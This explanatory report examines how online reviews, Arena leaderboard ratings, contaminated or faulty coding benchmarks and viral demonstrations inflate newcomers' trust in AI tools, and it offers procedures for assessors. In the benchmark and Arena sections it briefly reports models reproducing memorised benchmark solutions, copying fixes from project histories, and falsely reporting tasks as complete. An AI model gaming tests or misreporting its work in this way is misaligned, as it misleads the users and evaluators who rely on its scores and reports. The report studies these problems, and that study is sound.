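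The University of Florida's *Shopping online?* (2020) explains that fewer people try a product with a bad first review, so it has fewer chances to receive good reviews that could offset the first. A good first review attracts buyers, including some whom the product will disappoint, and their reviews can bring an exaggerated rating down, as happened with Li and Hitt's books.

The 0.29 stars are the gap between ratings on two sites, so they don't show how far either rating is from the truth. Part of the gap may come from good first reviews that inflated the rating on the other site. The researchers could not measure sales directly, so they inferred them from the number of reviews. Differences between the two sites' customers may also have affected both the first review and the later ones. The explanation is still plausible because the pattern recurs across products and pairs of sites.

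The order in which a site shows its reviews can strengthen the effect. Baek and colleagues study shoppers who read only the first few reviews on a site that puts the newest on top. In the simplest case, each shopper reads just one. Suppose that 70% of buyers write a good review and the rest write a bad one, and that 60% of shoppers buy when the top review is good but only 20% when it is bad. A good review then stays on top for fewer than two shoppers on average, and a bad one for five, before the next buyer's review replaces it. As a result, 56% of shoppers see a bad review, although only 30% of reviews are bad.

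Baek and colleagues found in simulations that this negative bias can outweigh the positive bias from self-selection. A tool's average rating may therefore be too high while the reviews people read are too harsh.

### Whether AI tools get the same correction

Buyers can correct an inflated reputation only if they notice that something is wrong. Someone with a weak vacuum cleaner can see the dust left on her carpet. A user of the tax tool may never learn that an answer was wrong, or may learn it from the tax office a year later, after she has posted a five-star review. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

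The effect on reviews is easy to calculate. Let r be the tool's reliability and d the share of its wrong answers that users notice. If they count every other answer as right, they will report a reliability of

reported reliability = 1 − d × (1 − r)

| Share of errors users notice | Reported reliability of a tool that is right 70% of the time | Trust error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 0 |
| Half | 85% | +15 points |
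| One in ten | 97% | +27 points |

Collecting more reviews doesn't correct for errors that users miss. If a tool is right 70% of the time and a thousand users each miss nine in ten of its errors, the average accuracy they report will be close to 97%. A less reliable tool can even get better reviews. Suppose one tool is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are obvious enough that users notice half of them. Another is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are subtle and users notice only a fifth. Users would report 95% accuracy for the first tool and 96% for the second.

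The reassuring results about learning from reviews don't cover reviewers who have missed most of an AI system's errors. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, customers post their reviews after experiencing the product's true quality. A reader could correct for missed errors only if she knew how many the reviewers had missed.

With household appliances, undeserved criticism tends to outlast undeserved praise. A bad first review can drive away people who would have corrected it, while good reviews of a weak vacuum cleaner attract buyers who will complain. If an AI tool has hidden errors, both could last, because bad reviews can still drive people away, and the people attracted by good reviews overlook the same errors and add more good reviews.

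How inflated reviews are depends on the task. A programmer soon notices code that won't run, so reviews of a coding assistant should reflect that failure fairly quickly. They will be slower to reflect security flaws in code that runs. Reviews are likely to be most inflated where checking takes effort and mistakes have no immediate consequences.

Star ratings of AI tools also reflect things other than accuracy. Users may take off a star for a price rise, a slow server or a refusal to answer. A falling rating is therefore weak evidence that users have found errors, and a stable one is weak evidence that the tool is as reliable as before. An average over several years may combine reviews of very different versions. Baek and colleagues show that when quality changes over time, showing customers the newest reviews first gives them more accurate beliefs than showing a random selection, though the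 advantage shrinks if quality changes often.

### How fake reviews add to the bias

Sellers can also post favourable reviews themselves or pay others to post them. Such reviews have the most effect while a product has few genuine ones. If five real users give a tool 3.8 stars on average, ten fake five-star reviews raise its rating to 4.6. With fifty real users and the same average, the ten fake reviews raise it only to 4.0.

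An early fake rating can also influence genuine ones. The up-votes that Muchnik and colleagues planted were in effect fake ratings, and real users responded by rating the comments higher. A fake complaint from a competitor could also do lasting harm if it keeps away the customers who would have contradicted it.

Economists disagree about whether fake reviews always mislead. Li and Hitt cite a theoretical study by Dellarocas (2006), which concluded that reviews can remain informative, or even become more so, because makers of the best products gain most from manipulating them. The best products would then have the most exaggerated ratings, so products would still be ranked in the right order. The argument is less convincing for AI tools with hidden errors. If customers can't tell a reliable tool from an unreliable one after using it, the maker of the unreliable one may gain just as much from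 faking reviews. Even if the ranking is accurate, inflated scores can lead new users to overestimate how often a tool is correct.

### How to check the reviews of a particular tool

An assessor who has measured a tool's reliability and its early users' beliefs can find out what the reviews add or leave out. The procedure below separates the main sources of bias.

1. Collect all the dated reviews and sort them by the tool's version. Plot the average of each month's new reviews, because a running average hides recent changes. A decline in the first weeks without any change in the tool or its price suggests that the most favourable users came first.
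2. Ask a random sample of users to rate the tool, including people who never posted a review and people who stopped using it. If the posted reviews are more favourable than the sample's ratings, users who post differ from those who don't, or some reviews are fake.
3. Offer free access to a random sample of people who haven't chosen the tool, and have them use it for their own tasks. If they get a lower share of right answers than existing users, the reviews describe a success rate that many newcomers won't match.
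4. Read a sample of reviews and note which tasks they mention, whether they make any claim about accuracy and whether the reviewer checked the output. "It wrote my tax letter in seconds" is no evidence that the letter was correct.
5. Estimate how many errors reviewers miss by testing some of them on known wrong outputs, as with the first users. If they notice three in ten, the formula above gives a reported reliability of 91% for a tool that is right 70% of the time.
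6. Recalculate the average without the first five reviews, and again without reviews that look fake, such as a burst of near-identical praise on one day. If the result hardly changes, fakes among those reviews probably aren't the main reason for a high rating, though they may have influenced the genuine reviews that followed.

Word of mouth leaves no archive, but the assessor can interview new users, asking who told them about the tool, what that person used it for and how many answers out of 100, from what they heard, it gets right. If she can also reach the person who recommended it, she can ask for their estimate and see whether the number rose or fell as it was passed on. She should also ask people who heard about the tool and decided against it, since new users will mostly have heard praise.

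## Checking what leaderboards and benchmark scores pass on

Reviews depend on what individual users happened to notice. Leaderboards and benchmark scores look more objective because they combine thousands of votes or test results into one number, which newcomers can easily take as a measure of reliability. Preference leaderboards rank models by which answers people prefer. Fixed benchmarks score a model's output against an answer key or a set of tests, so they come closer to measuring reliability, but leaked questions and faulty keys can distort the scores.

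### How votes become a rating

Arena, the best-known preference leaderboard, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has also gone by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports, which gives each model a rating R. The difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer model A to model B:

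P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

If model A has a rating of 1300 and model B has 1200, A should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 64% of their contests. The board's ratings are those that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared without a direct contest, through the opponents they share. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method assumes that the votes are a fair sample and that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C.

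A rating only compares models with each other. If every model began to make twice as many mistakes, the ratings might hardly move. Votes also don't record whether either answer was right. Suppose one tax tool is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly one of them is right on 38% of questions. If voters always spotted the right answer to those questions and chose at random on the rest, the better tool would win 55% of votes and lead by 35 rating points. But the people Steyvers and colleagues tested favoured the right answer only about 60% of the time. At that rate, the better tool would win 51% of votes and lead by 7 points. A more appealing writing style could easily put the worse tool ahead.

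Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the matter, alleges that Arena's voters skim answers for two seconds and reward length and heavy formatting. Arena has tried to remove some distortions from its ratings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began discarding votes from voters with statistically abnormal patterns in September 2025, and in May 2026 it corrected for a tendency in one type of contest to favour the answer on the left. Such corrections make the rating a better measure of what people prefer, but voters who don't check facts still can't reward accuracy.

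### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5 as "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, analysed data from two million contests and 243 models. They found that some developers had tested many variants in private and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs.

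This practice inflates scores even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer has ten versions of the tax tool, each right 70% of the time, and tests each on 200 questions. The scores will vary around 70% by chance, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 75%. If the developer publishes that result alone, anyone who believes it starts with a trust error of about 5 points.

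The same calculation works for ratings. The table assumes that the variants are identical, that each faces opponents of equal and known strength, and that there are no ties.

| Votes per variant | Standard error, in rating points | Average gain from best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation. They give the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. These figures are inconsistent, since more variants should give a larger gain. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than luck alone produces after a thousand votes.

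In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and adds that the gain shrinks as new votes come in. If a model gained 17 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes, only about 4 of those points would remain after 3,000 more votes.

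Larger gains are possible if the variants really differ, but then the chosen one is better at winning votes. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That fairly answers the charge that the rating is false, but it doesn't help a newcomer who wants to know how often the model is right, since the developer picked the variant that voters liked most.

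Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. The gap therefore isn't evidence that Arena treated the copies differently, but it shows that a developer could gain a few places by publishing whichever copy happened to score higher. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap at which the higher-rated variant would be expected to win 55% of direct contests.

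### How data from the leaderboard can raise a score

Developers whose models appear on Arena can collect the prompts that visitors type and use them to train later models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. OpenAI and Google models also appeared in far more contests, with a single model taking part in up to 34% of them on its busiest days, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller company.

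The researchers tested whether such data helps by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what human voters would do. The experiment still shows how a developer could improve a model's performance on one kind of test without improving it much elsewhere. A newcomer who took the higher score as a sign of general reliability would trust the model too much.

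### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it. Meta had submitted an experimental version optimised for conversation, and users had access to a different version, which probably explains why the ranking didn't match their experience.

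Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public inspection and added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

The votes for the experimental version may have been genuine, but it was misleading to let people apply its rating to a different model. Even so, users' complaints show that some people noticed the mismatch soon after release, so a high rank didn't determine their opinion of the model.

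### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues called for five reforms. Arena had adopted one of them outright by 2026, according to the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

| Reform that Singh and colleagues wanted | Arena's rules of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | No: developers receive the results for unreleased models privately |
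| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time | No: developers may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose contests so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly: most public models have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List all retired models | Yes: Arena keeps a public list |

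In September 2025, Arena also began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before releasing it. The label stays until enough new votes have come in. This deals with lucky scores if readers notice the label. To prevent another case like Llama 4, Arena requires developers that offer a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. A later version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test multiple variants in private.

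Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 and that every major lab uses the leaderboard. The companies Arena ranks may therefore also be its customers. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

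Some of Arena's newer measures come closer to measuring reliability than its votes do. In one test, Arena asked more than 80 models questions with nonsensical premises, and individual models clearly objected in anywhere from 2% to 91% of cases. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. Measures like these also depend on how errors are counted. When Arena changed how it detects failed computer commands that month, many models moved up or down the ranking for that skill.

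### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

The percentage of tasks a model solves on a fixed benchmark is too high if the model has already seen some of the answers, even though it looks like a direct measure of reliability. This contamination happens easily when the questions are public, because developers train models on text and code from the internet. If the tax tool gets 70% of new questions right, but a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it answers all of those correctly, it will score 0.8 × 70% + 20% = 76%.

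A faulty answer key can raise or lower the score. If the key marks one in ten of the tool's correct answers as wrong, the 76% falls to about 68%, which is nearly right only because two errors happen to offset each other.

Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI coding. In each of its 500 tasks, a model gets a real problem report from an open-source Python project and has to change the code to fix the problem. Tests that the model can't see check the change. OpenAI created this version in August 2024 by having software engineers remove bad tasks from an earlier one, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

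OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many of the tests are unfair. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of those tasks turned out to have serious flaws:

- In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.
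- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and all three reproduced specific details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact code change for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on outside knowledge of the project's history.

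About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so a programmer who solved every other task might still score only about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. Unfair tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so OpenAI's findings don't establish that this score was too high overall. They do show that a rising score could reflect better memory of the test, and that readers can't treat it as a success rate on unfamiliar code.

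OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated test can make rivals' models look better. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and researchers had found similar problems before. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan examined two older coding tests. Models did better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of that gap could arise because familiar kinds of problem are easier even for a model that has not memorised the answers.

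### When the replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and others also chose it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, would track models with the new test because it gave a clearer signal. In eight months, the best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249. Many had the same overly strict tests as before, but some had tests so incomplete that a partial solution could pass. Only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least ten of the 80 points must have come from tasks OpenAI considers broken.

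The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A developer who uses such a model to write new software can't expect the same success rate, because there will be no existing solution to copy.

Outsiders can rarely rule out contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. The safest tests use questions written after the model's training ended, or private ones that its developer has never seen. Even then, someone independent should check the answer key.

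### Whether scores reach ordinary users

A misleading score can inflate newcomers' trust only if they hear about it or about a judgement based on it. The evidence on this step is thin and mostly concerns professional buyers. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies, who now routinely use outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. Their employees may then receive a tool with a strong endorsement and never see the score behind the endorsement. But the survey doesn't show how accurate the buyers expect the tool to be. Some may use scores only to draw up a shortlist and then run their own tests.

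A ranking of AI models could plausibly draw ordinary users to the top models, much as the ranked song list drew listeners to the top songs in the music experiments by Salganik and colleagues. However, people can choose a highly ranked model without overestimating it, and many may use whatever assistant comes with their phone or office software.

Users doubted Llama 4 despite its rank, which is evidence against this effect. But the people who complained probably follow AI closely and compare many models, so they may not resemble the average newcomer. A newcomer with no other model to compare it with might have believed the ranking.

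An assessor can test this step for a particular system by asking newcomers whether they have seen a score or ranking for it, and how many of 100 stated tasks they expect it to get right. Showing the score to a random half of the newcomers before they estimate is a better test, because people who look up scores may differ from those who don't. If individual estimates typically vary by about 20 points, 200 people in each half are enough to detect an average shift of about 6 points.

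### Questions to ask about a score

1. Does it count votes or correct answers? Votes show which answers people prefer, and a rank of first place can go to a system that is often wrong.
2. Which version did the testers use? The name, date and settings should match those of the product on offer.
3. How many versions did the developer test, and did it publish all the results? If it published only the best, look for votes or tests from after the release.
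4. How large is the margin of error? A lead of 10 rating points means winning about 51% of contests, and it may be due to luck.
5. Could the model have seen the questions, or looked up the answers during the test?
6. Who checked the answer key, and how many faulty tasks did they find? An audit trail, a public record of such checks, makes this easier to answer.
7. How closely do the test tasks resemble the user's own? A score for fixing Python code is little guide to whether a model can answer tax questions.

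## Checking what press coverage and viral claims pass on

Newcomers who never look at a leaderboard may still see a headline or a video about an AI system. These usually report one impressive result, which is weak evidence of how often the system is right. Suppose the developer of the tax tool films it answering a hard question and publishes the best of three takes. If the tool has a 70% chance of answering correctly each time, the chance that at least one take shows a right answer is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The footage can be genuine, and a newcomer who has seen nothing else may still expect the tool to be right much more than 70% of the time.

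### How to trace a claim

An assessor who finds that newcomers have heard a striking claim about a system can trace it in six steps.

1. Find the original statement. Copy its exact words, its date and the version of the system, and save a copy, because people delete posts.
2. Write down what the evidence showed, such as a film clip, a test score or a body of code that anyone can run.
3. List what the developer left out. Common omissions are failed attempts, human help, editing, the comparison group and earlier work that already contained the answer.
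4. Estimate how far the claim spread, from view counts and from the outlets that repeated it.
5. Date the correction. The first public challenge and the developer's own admission may be years apart.
6. Estimate how far the correction spread. Check whether later articles mention it and whether the original is still online without a note.

### Demonstrations with hidden help

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X that seemed to drive itself across Silicon Valley. According to a caption, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the car had needed "no human input at all".

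A Reuters report in Claims Journal (2023) describes what Tesla's Autopilot video left out. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in July 2022 that the car had followed a predetermined route with the help of 3D mapping. Drivers had taken control during test runs, and a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build rather than what customers could buy. But The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* points out that the opening text described Autopilot only in the present tense.

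The *New York Times* reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, citing anonymous sources. Elluswamy's testimony became public in January 2023, when the video was still on Tesla's website. Tesla also gave owners the opposite message by telling them to keep their hands on the wheel.

The testimony came from a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang while he was using Autopilot. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that his distraction and Autopilot's limitations had probably caused the crash. That finding doesn't establish that he had seen the video or that it had made him trust the car more.

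A video that Google released in December 2023 seemed to show its Gemini model watching a person's hands and talking with them in real time. According to BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Gemini had actually received still images and typed prompts, some of which contained help that viewers couldn't see:

- Gemini seemed to identify a rubber duck after hearing that it squeaked. The squeak was real information, but it reached the model as a typed explanation.
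- Gemini seemed to follow a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. Google had told it where the ball was and shown it images that represented the swaps.
- Gemini seemed to invent a geography game on seeing a map. The prompt had already explained the game, and the user had given examples of a right and a wrong answer.

Google explained all this in a blog post published alongside the video, but the video's description mentioned only that Google had sped up the responses. The video had 1.6 million views when the BBC reported on it, though that figure doesn't measure how many viewers also read the blog post. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, later called the video "completely real" and said Google had shortened parts for brevity (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). The answers did come from Gemini, but a viewer would have underestimated how much help it needed.

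The start-up Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. In one video, the company claimed that Devin could earn money on Upwork, a site for freelance work. About a month after the launch, a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs criticized the video in detail, according to 80 Level's *First AI Software Engineer Creators Are Accused of Lying*. The channel's host, the software developer Carl Brown, objected that Devin hadn't completed the advertised task and had generated errors in its own code, as TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports.

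Brown examined only one job, so his critique is no better than the video as a measure of Devin's reliability. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* provides a better measure because it covers more than 20 tasks. If its 85% failure rate means 17 failures in 20 tasks, the true rate for such tasks could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The rate could also differ for other kinds of work.

People sometimes do the work that viewers attribute to an AI system. In early 2026, AI agents on the social network Moltbook appeared to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined when the accounts posted, because agents running on their own post at regular intervals and human prompting disrupts that rhythm. Li found that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article that describes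 the bots' posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". Stories like these can lead people to overestimate how independently a system acts, even if they have no opinion about its accuracy.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for its source. OpenAI's technical report explained how the company had worked out most of its other percentiles, but not this one. Martínez found a possible source in a footnote to a draft paper by the researchers who had run the exam. They wrote that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from one recent exam.

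No official percentiles exist for this exam, so GPT-4's rank depends on which unofficial comparison one uses. Its reported score of 298 out of 400 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart from the February exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers. Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank in other groups:

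| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the exam in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The estimates in the last two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve. Martínez's summary gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th among people who passed. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the researchers had graded the essays. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, an early report on his work.

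A percentile, like a leaderboard rating, is only a comparison, so even an undisputed one wouldn't show newcomers how reliable GPT-4 is. Learning the right percentile won't correct someone who takes "top 10%" to mean that GPT-4 answers 90% of legal questions correctly. Martínez also notes that the exam doesn't test the law of any particular state, and that lawyers' work has little in common with multiple-choice questions.

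### The Erdős problems, in 2025 and 2026

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps an online list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* shows how a series of posts in October 2025 made stronger and stronger claims about GPT-5's work on the list. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

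Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. The correction took only days because Bloom knew what "open" meant on his list.

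The criticism could also mislead people. The Decoder considered GPT-5's real achievement useful, because relevant papers can be hard to find when mathematicians use different terms for the same idea. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet", and a reader of that column might have concluded that GPT-5 was no help to mathematicians.

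Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two more announcements that followed within weeks. On Christmas morning, a student named Kevin Barreto posted an AI-generated proof of Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in 1977. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

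On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grew only slightly faster than n, as n^(1 + ε), with ε shrinking towards zero as n increases. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

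Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and Bloom contributed to a companion paper about it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* contrasts this checking with the claim made the previous October.

An assessor has to judge each claim against the system that existed when it was made. The success in May doesn't make Weil's claim about GPT-5 true, and anyone who dismissed the May announcement because of his mistake would have underestimated the newer model. OpenAI hadn't released that model, so the proof was poor evidence about the products people were using then.

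A list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate. Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5%. Solving nine research problems is impressive, but someone who hears only about those nine could greatly overestimate the agent's chance of solving the next one.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, both the praise and the criticism of an AI-built web browser went out of date within days. On 14 January, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, published a blog post about hundreds of AI agents that had spent almost a week building a browser from scratch and had written more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that his post drew over 6 million views.

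Two days after the blog post, a programmer tried to build the browser from the published code and got 34 errors. The programmer found no version that compiled cleanly among the last 100, according to *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026). Cursor had given no build instructions, though the programmer conceded that the company had never explicitly said the browser worked.

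Others doubted that the agents had started from scratch. A Hacker News comment on nindalf's page dismissed the result as "just servo" because the code used some of the same components as Servo, an existing browser engine. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, thought the agents had done more than connect existing parts, but he also thought the design was very bad.

By 19 January, Cursor had added build instructions. Willison followed them and got a working browser (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). It displayed Google's homepage and his own site mostly correctly, with some obvious glitches.

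Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, said in an interview (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison, 2026) that the agents had switched off JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, because that part wasn't ready. They had also chosen some outside components themselves. Lin had allowed small, temporary errors in the code because requiring every version to compile would have slowed the agents down.

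On 27 January, Willison (2026) reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that embedding-shapes had since built a basic browser in three days with a single AI agent. The failed builds were good evidence about the code Cursor first published, but poor evidence of what AI agents could do.

### How far corrections travel

The first public challenge came at very different speeds in these cases:

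| Claim | First public challenge | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's video, October 2016 | 2021 | The video was still on Tesla's website in January 2023 |
| GPT-4's percentile, March 2023 | Later in 2023 | The original researchers rejected the new estimate |
| Gemini's video, December 2023 | Within days | A Google vice president defended the video |
| Devin's Upwork video, March 2024 | April 2024 | Technology sites reported the criticism |
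| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, October 2025 | Within days | OpenAI staff apologised |
| Cursor's browser, January 2026 | Two days later | Cursor added build instructions |

Outsiders can respond quickly to a claim if they can check the evidence themselves. Anyone with the right software could try to build Cursor's browser from its source code, but only people involved in Tesla's video knew what had happened during filming.

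A quick correction may still reach few of the people who saw the original claim. Goldman's article on Cursor's browser came out a week after the criticism and did not mention the failed builds, although it called the browser buggy and incomplete. By contrast, Smithsonian Magazine reminded readers of the false Erdős claim seven months later. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* also brought Martínez's estimates to a general audience.

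Only some corrections reached the press in these examples, and the examples can't establish how often corrections usually do. That would require comparable audience figures for each claim and its correction. The examples may also make corrections look more common than they are, because exaggerated claims that nobody challenged could not have been included.

How much error a correction removes depends on two shares. Let E be the average trust error among people who believed the claim, c the share of them who hear the correction, and a the share of those hearers who accept it. If accepting it gives them the right belief, then

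remaining error = E × (1 − c × a)

Suppose a viral post convinces people that the tax tool is right 95% of the time, which is 25 points too high. If a correction reaches a fifth of them and half of those believe it, the average error falls to 22.5 points. If it reaches four-fifths and 90% of those believe it, the average error falls to 7 points.

### Whether coverage changes what people believe

None of the cases shows that a claim led later users to rely more on a system. A view count can't show whether viewers believed a video, used the product or accepted wrong output from it.

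Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, published by the German research institute IZA, tested how Americans react to news about AI and other kinds of science. In March and April 2024, they randomly assigned 1,491 adults to read three short texts, either all about AI advances or all about non-AI advances. Participants rated how much they trusted each advance, from 1 to 5, based on the information given.

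| Topic | AI text | Non-AI text | Difference in trust, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | −1.22 |

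People trusted the AI advance less in every topic. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.75 standard deviations would mean that the average reader of the AI text was less trusting than about 77% of readers of the other text. In the language topic, fear explained the largest part of the gap that the researchers could account for. In medicine it was a lack of excitement, and in relationships it was a lower expected benefit to society. The gap was wider among women than among men in all three topics.

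These results don't show that reading about AI lowered anyone's trust. The experiment had no comparison group that read nothing, so the AI texts may have raised trust in AI while leaving it below trust in other advances. The paired texts also differed in more than the use of AI. For example, a text about a chatbot companion, which is a product, was paired with one about the brain chemistry of love, which is a scientific finding. People rated their trust in an advance but didn't estimate how often a system would be right, so we can't tell from the experiment whether their trust was inflated.

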